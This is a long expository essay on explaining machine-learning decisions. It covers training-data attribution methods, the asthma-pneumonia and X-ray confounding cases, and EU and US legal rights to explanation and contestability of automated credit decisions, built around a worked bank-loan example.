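The tree bases its prediction entirely on customers like her. The regression gives them about half of the weight and gives existing customers without high debt a negative weight. If 40 more of the 400 existing customers without high debt had defaulted, the regression would have predicted a risk 4.8 points *lower* for her, which few people would guess from the formula 1.4 + 10.8 + 13.4. The intercept would have risen by 8.8 points, but the coefficients for debt and for being new would have fallen by 6.4 and 7.2 points.

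The forest in the last column has three trees. One separates all four groups, one splits only on debt, and one splits only on whether the customer is new. To find the weights, we look up the leaf she reaches in each tree, divide a weight of 1 equally among the past borrowers in that leaf, and average over the trees. She shares a leaf with 300 people in the debt tree, so each gets 1/300, and with 400 in the customer tree, so each gets 1/400. In a real forest, a past case counts twice in a tree if that tree's random resample contains it twice. *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (2022) proves that weights of this kind reproduce a forest's predictions exactly.

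An older measure counts only the trees in which two cases share a leaf. *Quantile Regression using Random Forest Proximities* (2024) explains that only the newer weights recover the forest's predictions exactly. In the small forest, weighting past borrowers by the older count would give 20% instead of 24.7%, because the count doesn't adjust for how many people are in each leaf. An analyst who lists "the most similar past cases" should therefore say which measure produced the list.

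Economists have begun to use these weights to explain forecasts. *LGB+* (2026), which combines a linear model with boosted trees, reports that one of its forecasts draws on all past recessions. The four quarters up to early 2009 get the largest weight of any year, 0.35, most of it from the linear part. An economist can dispute that explanation by arguing that the present doesn't resemble 2008.

A case with zero weight can still have affected the model. The 300 new customers without high debt have zero weight in the four-group tree, but the tree separates them from the refused borrower only because they defaulted less often. The weights show which outcomes the model averaged, but not how training chose the groups. Domingos's theorem also gives a sum over training cases for neural networks, but its terms are much harder to interpret.

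### Training the model without a group

The bank can find out what a group of past cases contributed to training by leaving the group out and training the model again. Brandsæter and Glad (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, turn this into a Shapley calculation in which the players are groups of training cases instead of features. The value of a set of groups is the prediction of a model trained only on those groups.

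Suppose the bank divides its records into existing and new customers. It must also choose a prediction for a model with no data, and it uses the overall default rate of 10%. The training data for a model built only on existing customers has no examples of new ones, so we assume that the model ignores the column recording whether a customer is new. The predictions for the refused borrower are then as follows.

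| Training data | Four-group model | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Existing customers only | 5% | 5% |
| New customers only | 40% | 40% |
| Everyone | 40% | 25.6% |

For the four-group model, adding the existing customers lowers the prediction by 5 points if they are added first and changes nothing if they are added second. Their share is the average of these two effects, −2.5 points, and the new customers' share is +32.5. For the regression, the shares are −9.7 for existing customers and +25.3 for new customers. Existing customers have a larger effect in the regression because it must use one debt coefficient for everybody.

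These shares depend on the starting value, which is what the model predicts with no data. Brandsæter and Glad usually set it to zero, which would change the existing customers' share in the four-group model from −2.5 to +2.5. Saying that a group "raised" or "lowered" a prediction therefore means little without giving the starting value.

Brandsæter and Glad applied the method to a linear model that predicts how many bicycles people will rent on a given day. They divided the training days into seven groups by temperature. For two cold days, the groups with the hottest days raised the prediction considerably. Rentals level off in hot weather, so the hot days make the fitted line less steep and lift its cold end. With a nearest-neighbour model instead, hot days mainly affected predictions for hot days. Shapley values for the features had shown only that temperature mattered.

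The same calculation can help locate bad data if it is applied to the squared error instead of the prediction. Brandsæter and Glad changed the recorded rentals for two days, then predicted rentals for those days and 14 unaffected ones. The group with the false records increased the error on the two altered days and reduced it on the other 14. They knew the correct numbers for the altered days, so an analyst would need some trustworthy outcomes to do the same.

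In another test, they simulated a bank that sets loan sizes without using the applicant's country of birth, but they still grouped past customers by country. When the other features were related to country, past customers from one country reduced the loan sizes of new applicants from that country more than those of other applicants. Feature attributions could not have included country, because it wasn't a feature. The comparison between applicants is essential because, when the features were unrelated to country, the groups still had different shares, but each group's share was about the same for every applicant.

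A model of the forces on a ship's hull provides some evidence that the shares contain useful information. Brandsæter and Glad collected new training data from 33 sea conditions in proportion to each condition's share in reducing error. This cut the squared error on extreme forces by 26% for a random forest and 33% for a nearest-neighbour model, compared with sampling all conditions equally. Brandsæter and Glad have not tested whether people understand the explanations.

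The main drawback is that the model has to be retrained for each combination of groups. Seven groups allow 128 combinations, though the bank could reuse the trained models for every later applicant. Treating each past case separately would create far too many combinations, so Brandsæter and Glad use a random sample of the possible orders in which data can be added, and they recommend groups that mean something to the reader.

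### Splitting cases by how the model treats them

In the examples so far, a person chose the groups. An algorithm can also search for them by measuring how the model's predictions change when an input changes. For each past borrower, the bank changes debt from "no" to "yes" and records the change in the prediction. The change is 30 points for each of the 400 new customers and zero for each of the 600 existing ones.

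The algorithm then tries each possible split and keeps the one that leaves the changes most uniform within the groups. The variance of the changes is 216 before any split. Splitting by debt reduces it only to 214, while splitting by customer status reduces it to zero, so the algorithm splits by status and stops. The resulting explanation is that debt adds 30 points for new customers and nothing for existing ones. *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that partition the data in this general way. REPID uses a tree to group cases with similar response curves, and GADGET extends the idea to several features at once.

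Meng and colleagues call an explanation for such a group a cohort explanation. They point out that averaging ordinary attributions within a group is not enough, because each attribution may depend on cases outside the group. For example, an existing customer's high debt gets the misleading +4.5 points when the reference is all borrowers, but zero when the reference is only existing customers.

Their method, CohEx, therefore alternates between two steps:

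1. It assigns each case to the nearest of several randomly chosen centres and computes the attributions again, using only cases in the same group.
2. It moves, adds or removes centres so that cases in a group have similar attributions, then returns to the first step.

The algorithm stops when the groups no longer improve, repeats this from new random centres, and keeps the best result. With Shapley values, a user would need to average the sizes of the shares, ignoring their signs, because positive and negative shares can cancel out. Among the bank's new customers, for example, debt gets +22.5 points for each of the 100 people who have it and −7.5 for each of the 300 who don't, so the signed shares average zero.

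Meng and colleagues compared CohEx with REPID on a model of hourly bicycle rentals, after adapting REPID to use the same attributions as CohEx. Lower values are better for the first two measures. The last measure is how closely the groups from separate runs match, where 100% means the groups are identical and about 0% means they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Measure | CohEx | REPID |
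|---|---|---|
| Variation of attributions within groups | 0.32 | 1.16 |
| Influence of cases outside the group | 0.50 | 2.53 |
| Agreement between runs | 44% | 100% |

CohEx describes its groups more accurately, but a reviewer who runs it again will probably get different groups. REPID's groups are also easier to explain to a borrower, because REPID defines them by the answers to a few questions rather than by distance from a centre. A bank that has to defend a decision months later therefore has good reason to accept REPID's less uniform groups.

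Pastor (2021), in *Pattern-based algorithms for Explainable AI*, searches for groups where a classifier behaves differently from its overall record, for example by making more errors. Each group is a combination of feature values, such as "new customer, high debt", and must contain a minimum share of the data. A search of this kind could find that the bank's regression underestimates the risk of new customers with high debt by 14.4 points. Such a group shows where the model behaves unusually, but it is not necessarily the group of past cases that caused the behavior. In the loan table the two groups are the same because the model's prediction for each kind of borrower depends on the past borrowers of that kind.

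### Removing single cases

Influence functions estimate what would happen if someone removed one training case and trained the model again. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the usual formula for the influence of training case z on the model's error for a new case z′:

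I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The last term, ∇L(z), is the gradient of the error on the training case z. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training error curves around the final parameters. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H estimates how far the parameters would move if z were removed. The first term converts that movement into a change in error on the new case. A positive result means that removing z would increase that error.

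For the four-group model, the method estimates that each of the 40 defaulters like the refused borrower raises her predicted risk by 0.6 points. The bank can check this estimate by retraining the model.

| Defaulters removed | Estimated prediction | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.4% | 39.4% |
| 20 | 28% | 25% |
| 40 | 16% | 0% |

The estimate is excellent for removing one person but useless for removing the whole group, because it assumes that every removal has the same effect, when each defaulter actually matters more as fewer borrowers are left. Duplicates make the problem more extreme. Brandsæter and Glad note that if two training cases are identical, removing one may not change the model at all, while removing both changes it a great deal.

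According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which is rarely the case for neural networks. Training the same network twice can also give different results, and that random variation may be larger than the effect of one case.

Better approximations exist for small removals. *MAGIC* (2025) compares predicted outputs with those of models retrained after dropping random training cases. With 1% of the data dropped, its predictions correlated almost perfectly with the real outputs, while the older methods' correlations were often below 0.4. MAGIC's accuracy fell with 20% dropped, for the same reason as in the loan example. Sindlinger and colleagues left methods of this type out of their tests because these methods are hard to scale to many questions.

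The most direct check is to remove the named group, retrain several times, and compare the result with removing random groups of the same size. Sindlinger and colleagues mention a study by Dai and colleagues that used such a comparison for 15 points of English grammar. The study's grammatical filters had missed some sentences, and removing the most influential of these lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. The bank could run this test in minutes, but the developer of a large language model could not. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) notes that because repeated retraining takes so much computation, researchers judge attribution methods by how well they perform on related tasks, such as finding the source of a fact.

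### Tracing what a language model learned

Sindlinger and colleagues did retrain, using small language models. They found every sentence they could that contained a certain grammatical construction or stated a certain fact, then trained one model with those sentences and one without. They took questions that only the first model answered correctly and checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences.

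For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential training sentences contained the same construction. For words such as "himself", the figure was only 30% with the best method. For facts, it was at most 35% with one body of text and at most 26% with Wikipedia. A simple keyword search found the "himself" sentences perfectly and matched the best influence method on one other construction, but it did worse on the rest.

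A sentence that lacks the construction can still have taught the model something relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself". But for facts, 66% of the most influential sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. Someone who asked for the source of a statement would mostly get sentences that don't support it.

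Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found one cause of such failures. They trained a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. With one document per fact, the method TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero.

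The evidence in a document is usually in a few words, and the standard methods average over all of them. The usual measure of error makes this worse. If the model gives a word the probability p, then

gradient of usual error = (1 − p) × gradient of log-odds error

Once the model is 99% sure of a word, the usual gradient for that word is a hundredth of the alternative one. The words that state a fact therefore count least once the model has learned that fact well. Yu and colleagues changed the error measure and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. In a test with irrelevant documents, one simple method found 1% of the correct documents at first, 30% or 35% with either change alone, and 100% with both. Across several methods and settings, the improvement was 35 to 72 percentage points.

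These facts were artificial, and keyword search also did well on them because each contained distinctive words. But changing the error measure also improved results by a factor of up to 4.9 on a separate benchmark that includes retraining. The improvement looks real, although nobody can yet assume that the documents at the top of such a list are the ones that mattered.

Attribution also takes a lot of computing. Sindlinger and colleagues used 1,730 hours of graphics-processor time, including failed runs, although their models were small and they searched only a sample of about five million sentences. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) explains that storing a full gradient for every document is infeasible for large models. A method called LoRIF stores a compressed version instead, which makes attribution possible for models with 70 billion parameters.

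### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

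The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than in the general population. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that kept those patients alive.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They could have corrected this pattern, for example by removing the asthma column, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also received more intensive treatment and therefore looked safe. So they chose to use logistic regression on patients, despite its lower accuracy. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could see the coefficient and change it.

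Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with a few pairs of features to the records of 14,199 patients from the project. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.846). It again predicted a lower risk for people with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these last two groups also received earlier or more aggressive care. A doctor can delete the term for any of these conditions from the model or redraw it so that it raises the risk.

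To explain the asthma prediction, someone needs to know which feature affected it, which group of past patients it was based on, and how their data came about. An attribution method could show that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The records of past asthma patients could show that unusually few had died, which would make the prediction look better founded. Only someone who knew how the hospitals had treated these patients could see why the rule was dangerous. More records from the same hospitals, or a data attribution method that correctly identified the surviving asthma patients, would have confirmed the pattern.

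If the records include treatment, an analyst can add it as a feature. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) predicts that a retrained model would then show asthma raising the risk. That seems likely, but only if the records include enough asthma patients who did not receive intensive care. Otherwise, the model cannot separate the effect of asthma from the effect of intensive care.

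Whether the original pattern is a mistake depends on what people want to predict. Caruana (2022) considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers, who want to know how patients will fare under the care they normally get. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to decide what care patients get.

### A hospital hidden in an X-ray

In image data, the misleading feature may not have its own column to inspect. For *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking the images by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861.

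The networks correctly identified an image's hospital more than 99.9% of the time. A network trained on images from both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University. Different patients and equipment may account for part of the drop. Still, the first score was clearly too favourable a measure of how well the network recognised pneumonia.

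A map of the most important pixels might have highlighted the edges of the image without explaining why they mattered. Grouping the training images by hospital and comparing pneumonia rates shows why the edges could help predict pneumonia. The developers can then measure accuracy within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, and test the network on images from a new hospital.

### Checking a group before relying on it

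A search through enough groups will find some that look alarming by chance. With 35 yes/no features, there are 2,380 groups defined by the values of two features. If each group contained ten borrowers and the true default rate was 10% everywhere, about 30 groups would still have four or more defaults. If the bank reported only the worst group, its 40% default rate would look just like the result for the refused borrower.

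The bank can guard against this by searching for groups in one part of its records and measuring their default rates in another. It can also require stronger evidence when it has searched more groups. To keep the chance of even one false alarm among 2,380 groups below 5%, the bank should accept only differences that are at least about 4.3 times their standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). The default rate of the 100 new customers with high debt differs from everyone else's by more than ten standard errors, well above this threshold.

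Caruana and colleagues faced the same question about the effect of age. Their model showed a jump in the risk of death at 67, another at 86, and a fall after 100. They fitted it to 100 random resamples of the data, which showed how much each part of the curve varied. The jump at 67 looked fairly reliable, and they suggest that retirement might explain it. They were less sure about the jump at 86 and proposed training on another sample to see whether it persisted. The fall after 100 was probably due to chance, since the data included very few patients over 95.

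Even with reliable groups, the bank can describe the same rates in ways that suggest different explanations. It could say that high debt raises the predicted risk from 10% to 40% among new customers and has no effect among existing ones. It could also say that being new raises the risk from 5% to 40% among people with high debt, and from 5% to 10% among the rest. Both statements are true, but the first suggests that the problem is debt, while the second suggests that it is the bank's lack of experience with the customer. A reviewer can ask for all four rates, or for the best alternative split when there are too many groups to list. If an algorithm chose the groups, the reviewer should also ask how often it finds the same ones on resampled data.

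Past cases may also be private. The bank cannot give the refused borrower the files of 40 people who defaulted, but it can tell her that 40 of 100 did. Such counts are safe only if the groups are large enough, since a group of one reveals that person's outcome. Repeated reports can also reveal an outcome. If the bank reports 40 defaults among 100 borrowers and later 39 among 99, anyone who knows whose record was deleted can work out that this person defaulted. The bank can set a minimum group size, round its figures, and compare each new report with earlier ones before releasing it. Its reviewer, who checks the groups against the original records, would need confidential access to those records.

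## How practitioners use explanations

Developers, doctors and scientists also ask for explanations, but they use them differently from the refused borrower and the bank's reviewer.

Developers have benefited most from explanations so far. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed people at organisations that used machine-learning models. Most of the explanations they found went to engineers debugging a model, not to the people its decisions affected. The same seems to be true of banks. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) reports that banks tend to choose simple models that are accurate enough and use explanations mainly to improve them. He relies partly on research from a few years ago and partly on his own experience of building such systems.

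### Finding faults before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can check whether it relies on something it shouldn't by running an attribution method on some cases and looking for features that make no sense. In a typical example, a model used the word "Posting" to recognise messages about atheism. That one word was enough to raise doubts about the data, so the explanation didn't have to be complete or exact.

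Bad explanations do less harm in this use than in most others. If the list contains a false alarm, the developer can change the suspicious feature, run the model again and see that nothing changes. A list that looks sensible is more dangerous, because she may stop looking for problems. Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied this problem in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), working with 11 data scientists who used two popular explanation tools and surveying 197 others. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and that few could correctly describe what the plots showed.

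Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a more modest view, in which explanations serve as a sanity check. On this view, better data preparation and tests for unfamiliar inputs are more efficient than explanations for dealing with such faults. For example, testing the pneumonia network on X-rays from a new hospital system revealed the problem without any explanation. An explanation was useful afterwards, for working out what the network had relied on.

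### Validating a bank's model

The bank's reviewer asks about the whole model rather than one refusal. Huang and Grote call this justification, and they distinguish it from recourse and contestability. Recourse tells an applicant what to change to get a better decision next time. Contestability means the applicant has enough information to demand that the bank revoke a decision it has already made.

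A model's record on new cases does more to justify using it than an explanation of any single prediction does. But that record can be incomplete. A bank that refuses new customers with high debt, for example, never learns whether they would have repaid unless it approves a few of them as a test.

Explanations can help a practitioner decide what else to test. For example, if she learns that model A uses debt and model B uses savings, she can test the models on applicants with both high debt and high savings.

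A list of features won't show the bank's reviewer that a model is predicting the wrong thing. Huang and Grote mention the use of health costs as a measure of health needs. Some patients cost little because they received little care, so a model could predict costs accurately and still direct help to the wrong people. The fault is in the label. To find a similar fault, the reviewer would have to ask exactly what the bank's records count as a default.

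She can then approve the model, limit which applicants it may assess, or send it back. The bank can publish her main findings in a model card, a short document about a model's performance and the choices behind it. Huang and Grote don't expect customers to repeat this work, which takes statistical training, but they think customers are entitled to know that competent people have done it. The bank has to show that its model is reliable, but a customer who contests a decision has to find the mistake herself.

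People can be harmed when officials don't question a model. Górski cites several Dutch childcare benefit cases in which opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families, and the authorities relied on the results because the "computer said so".

### Supporting a clinician

A doctor often has very little time to interpret a single patient's score. If the score comes with a list of the features that raised it, she can check whether their values are correct and consider information the model lacks. For instance, a doctor who sees that blood pressure medication raised a woman's score in the New Zealand heart disease model won't stop the medication to lower the score.

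The list can't prove that the score is right for this patient. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued this in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, calling the hopes for current explanation methods in health care false. They recommended thorough testing of medical models instead. A doctor could agree with them and still use the list to catch a wrong entry.

*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats explaining as a task for an organisation, not only for an individual user. Staff need time to consider an explanation and may need help from colleagues with other expertise. Someone also has to pass the explanation on to the affected person in words that person can understand and act on. In a hospital, this will often be the doctor, so software that produces explanations adds to her workload as well as informing her work.

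### Drawing scientific hypotheses

Scientists can use an explanation to decide what to investigate. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021), Davies, Veličković and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a property of knots, called the signature, from measurements of their geometry. An attribution method picked out three measurements as the most important. The mathematicians on the team used these to guess a formula and found counterexamples to it. They then proved a corrected version, which holds whether or not the attribution described the network faithfully.

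In other sciences, researchers have to rely on experiments instead of proof. A biologist can take a model's ranking of genes and test the top few in the laboratory. Because equally accurate models can pick different genes, comparing several models first would help her choose her experiments. If a hypothesis is wrong, she loses some time and money. Someone refused credit is in a weaker position, because they can't experiment on the lender's model and have to rely on what the lender tells them.

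### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The main European case on what companies must tell such a person is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025.

A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The agency objected that this would reveal a trade secret. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law, because CK could not understand how it had arrived at her score from what it had sent her, which was the score and a statement that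 it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

The information also appeared to be false. When CK tried to have the 2019 decision enforced, a Vienna court noticed that the score she had received showed *very good* credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. The court appointed an expert, who said the agency should disclose at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

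The Vienna court asked the EU court whether the GDPR requires so much. The EU court ruled that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result (paragraph 58). Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59). The court cited official guidelines under which companies should find simple ways to describe their criteria (paragraph 60). CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the company must give her an explanation even if the process is complex (paragraph 61).

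According to paragraph 62, the national court could find it sufficient for the agency to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. For the refused borrower, it could be a single sentence: "We would have granted the loan if your debt had not been high."

The court required an explanation because people cannot properly contest a decision unless they understand what led to it. It also held that the agency must explain how it arrived at the actual assessment, so pointing to the favourable score it sent to CK is not enough. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it has to show that information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot exempt all such information from disclosure in advance.

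The judgment doesn't give CK the expert's list and offers little guidance on how she could check that an explanation matches what the agency did. She has a separate right to see her own data and make sure they are correct. But a counterfactual explanation can be as false as the score she received, and to check it she would need a regulator or a court to examine the model itself.

### Duties to give reasons in December 2026

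Several laws now require explanations, and they differ in when they apply.

| Rule | Applies when | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A computer alone makes a decision with serious effects | The procedure and principles actually applied |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation, a chance to respond and a review |
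| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with serious effects rests on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses credit | The specific reasons |

The GDPR's condition is less strict than it looks, because the EU court decided in the SCHUFA case of December 2023 that an agency's credit score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The condition in the Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), which applies from 20 November 2026, is even easier to meet, because automated processing only has to be *involved*. The explanation it requires must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision.

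Górski complains that "logic" has no settled meaning here. It could mean a statement that the bank used a computer, a list of the data, the general weight of each factor, or all the formulas. Before the 2025 judgment, courts in Amsterdam and Austria had accepted weights that described all cases together. From such an average, the refused borrower would learn that debt adds about ten points to risk, when it added 30 to hers. The 2025 judgment concerns how a company reached "a specific result", which makes an average hard to defend as a full answer.

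The AI Act's Article 86 probably won't help her. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead for credit scoring. Article 86 could matter more to a job applicant, who has no equivalent directive.

It isn't clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main obligations for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but did not amend or delay Article 86. The privacy think tank FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. Read literally, Article 86 has therefore applied since then. But the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed, so a company could argue that no system officially counts as high-risk until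 December 2027. The act will also generally not cover a system that was on the market before the postponed rules start, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders could not use complex algorithms if doing so prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the bureau withdrew its circulars on the subject on 12 May 2025, but the duty in the statute remained. A lender that says its model is too complex to explain therefore still risks breaking the law. Colorado will require explanations of important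 automated decisions, in lending and elsewhere, from 1 January 2027.

In the United States, a lender's notice to the refused borrower could list "high debt" and "new customer" as reasons. Both are specific and accurate, but she couldn't tell from them that changing either one alone would have got her the loan.

### Lawful explanations of wrong decisions

Górski argues that explanation rights can become a "regulatory fiction", in which a company complies formally but the customer learns nothing she can use. He cites studies in which people without a background in machine learning didn't know how to interpret the output of LIME, SHAP and a similar method for images. Tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the facts and chains of argument they normally work with. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues more broadly that legal and machine reasoning are so different that a right to explanation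 reassures and misleads people.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) make the most precise version of the criticism in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They begin by defining when a decision is wrong by the lender's own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so in one sense it makes a mistake whenever it refuses someone who would have repaid. But the bank also accepts risk up to a limit. In a narrower sense, a refusal is a mistake only if the applicant's true risk, given her features, is within that limit.

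These standards can differ widely, as they do for the refused borrower. If her true risk of default is 40%, the bank correctly applied its 20% limit when it refused her. Yet 60 of every 100 people like her would have repaid, and she can't learn from an explanation of the model whether she is one of them.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that common explanations don't establish a mistake in the narrower sense either. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who earns 29,900 euros, and she learns from a counterfactual explanation that it would have approved her at 30,000. She objects that people with such similar incomes should get the same decision. If she is right, the model got one of the two decisions wrong, but that could be the approval at 30,000, in which case her refusal was correct.

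A LIME explanation gives the applicant even weaker grounds for challenging a refusal. It might show that asking for a *larger* loan would improve her chances. If that is as absurd as it sounds, the model's estimates are wrong somewhere near her case, but they could still be on the correct side of the limit, so the decision might not be wrong. Almost every model has errors somewhere, so a bank has little reason to reverse a refusal because of one.

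### Evidence that could overturn a refusal

The researchers propose three kinds of evidence that would give her a stronger case.

The simplest case is a wrong entry in the data. Suppose the bank's file lists a debt that the refused borrower has already paid off. With the entry corrected, the bank's model predicts a 10% risk of default, and the bank can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model. To find such errors, people need to see the data the bank used and find out what the model would have predicted from other data.

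Rival models provide another kind of evidence. Suppose the bank trains 20 equally good models, of which 14 would refuse an applicant and 6 would approve her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 6 models are wrong, so a model chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report this figure. It is a good reason for a person to review the case, but it seems too weak to overturn the refusal by itself, because it doesn't show which models are right. It also doesn't help the refused borrower if all the rivals refuse her, as models A and B do.

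An applicant can also offer facts that the model doesn't use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. A loan officer would normally consider such a fact, and the researchers think a bank that uses a model should too. But the bank has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to argue that it lowers her risk enough to change the decision.

In support of this proposal, Freiesleben and colleagues offer a theorem that extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the predictions are as good as the evidence allows. This is true when the bank's limit is 50%, but it can fail at other limits. Suppose the bank knew only which customers were new. It would predict default rates of 5% for existing customers and 17.5% for new ones, approve all 1,000, and be wrong about the 100 who default. Once it also knows about debt, it refuses the 100 new customers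 with high debt, 60 of whom would have repaid. It still approves 60 customers who default, so it makes 120 wrong decisions in total.

The bank still gains from knowing about the debt. A limit of 20% makes sense if a default costs the bank four times as much as turning away a good customer, and on that assumption its losses fall from 400 to 300. But the number of people it wrongly refuses rises from none to 60. Extra evidence helps the lender on average but doesn't necessarily help applicants, which is a reason to let applicants decide what to add.

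### Letting people query the model

Huang and Grote agree that counterfactual explanations are a poor tool for finding errors in the data or the computation. The lender normally chooses which counterfactual to give, and may not choose the one that would expose the error. If the refused borrower's file wrongly shows high debt, the lender could truthfully tell her that it would have approved her if she had already been a customer. She would then have no reason to check the entry for debt.

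They therefore suggest letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own. If an applicant changes "high debt" to "no" and the model approves her, she knows that this entry decided the case and is worth checking. Freiesleben and colleagues propose similar access. They argue that the GDPR may already require it, since the right to an explanation needn't be limited to today's popular methods, though none of the court rulings they cite goes that far.

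They acknowledge that a lender would have to train several models, answer each applicant's submissions, and accept that queries could reveal how its model works. They respond that the right to contest a decision means little without this information, and that a lender unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. The limit on queries should reduce the risk to trade secrets, although several applicants could pool their results.

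Górski proposes a different remedy, which is to have lenders justify the decision rather than describe the computation. He points out that nobody expects a judge to report which neurons fired during a case, because a judgment has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them. A Polish court that consults an expert also can't justify its ruling just by saying that the expert decided. Likewise, a bank that buys a credit score should have to give its own reasons.

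Such a justification would be easier to read and dispute. But a bank could write a persuasive one that has nothing to do with why its model refused the loan. The EU court guards against that by demanding the principles "actually applied", so a justification should accompany a faithful account of the model, not replace it.

### The case for the present rules

The present rules call for a short explanation, for good reasons. Huang and Grote describe critics who think that a right to explanation demands more openness from algorithms than people expect of service industries, public policy or even good scientific practice. A loan officer who refuses someone after an interview doesn't have to say how 20 equally competent colleagues would have decided. The critics use this double standard to argue against a broad right to explanation, but it is also a reason to prefer a modest rule to the more demanding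 proposals.

A short counterfactual is also easy to produce and doesn't require the lender to reveal its model. Most people can understand one, since children learn sometime between the ages of five and twelve to reason about how things might have gone differently. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) notes that legal explanations may address an "average" customer or patient, so they don't always have to suit one particular person.

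Freiesleben and colleagues find, convincingly, that explanations alone can't overturn a decision. The best argument for the rules is that they combine the right to an explanation with other connected rights. A European applicant can also see her data and have errors corrected. She can give her point of view and ask a person to intervene, which lets her submit new facts. Of the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues want, only disagreement between rival models has no obvious place in the present rules.

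These rights still depend on someone enforcing them. CK won a final decision in October 2019, but in February 2025 the courts were still deciding what the agency had to tell her.

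## What a useful explanation should contain

The bank can now name the features behind its refusal, count the past cases and check what result a different entry would have produced, but it still has to decide which of these facts to include in an explanation. Philosophers and psychologists studied what makes an explanation good long before anyone asked this about machine learning, and the bank can take some tests from their theories.

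### Why this and not that

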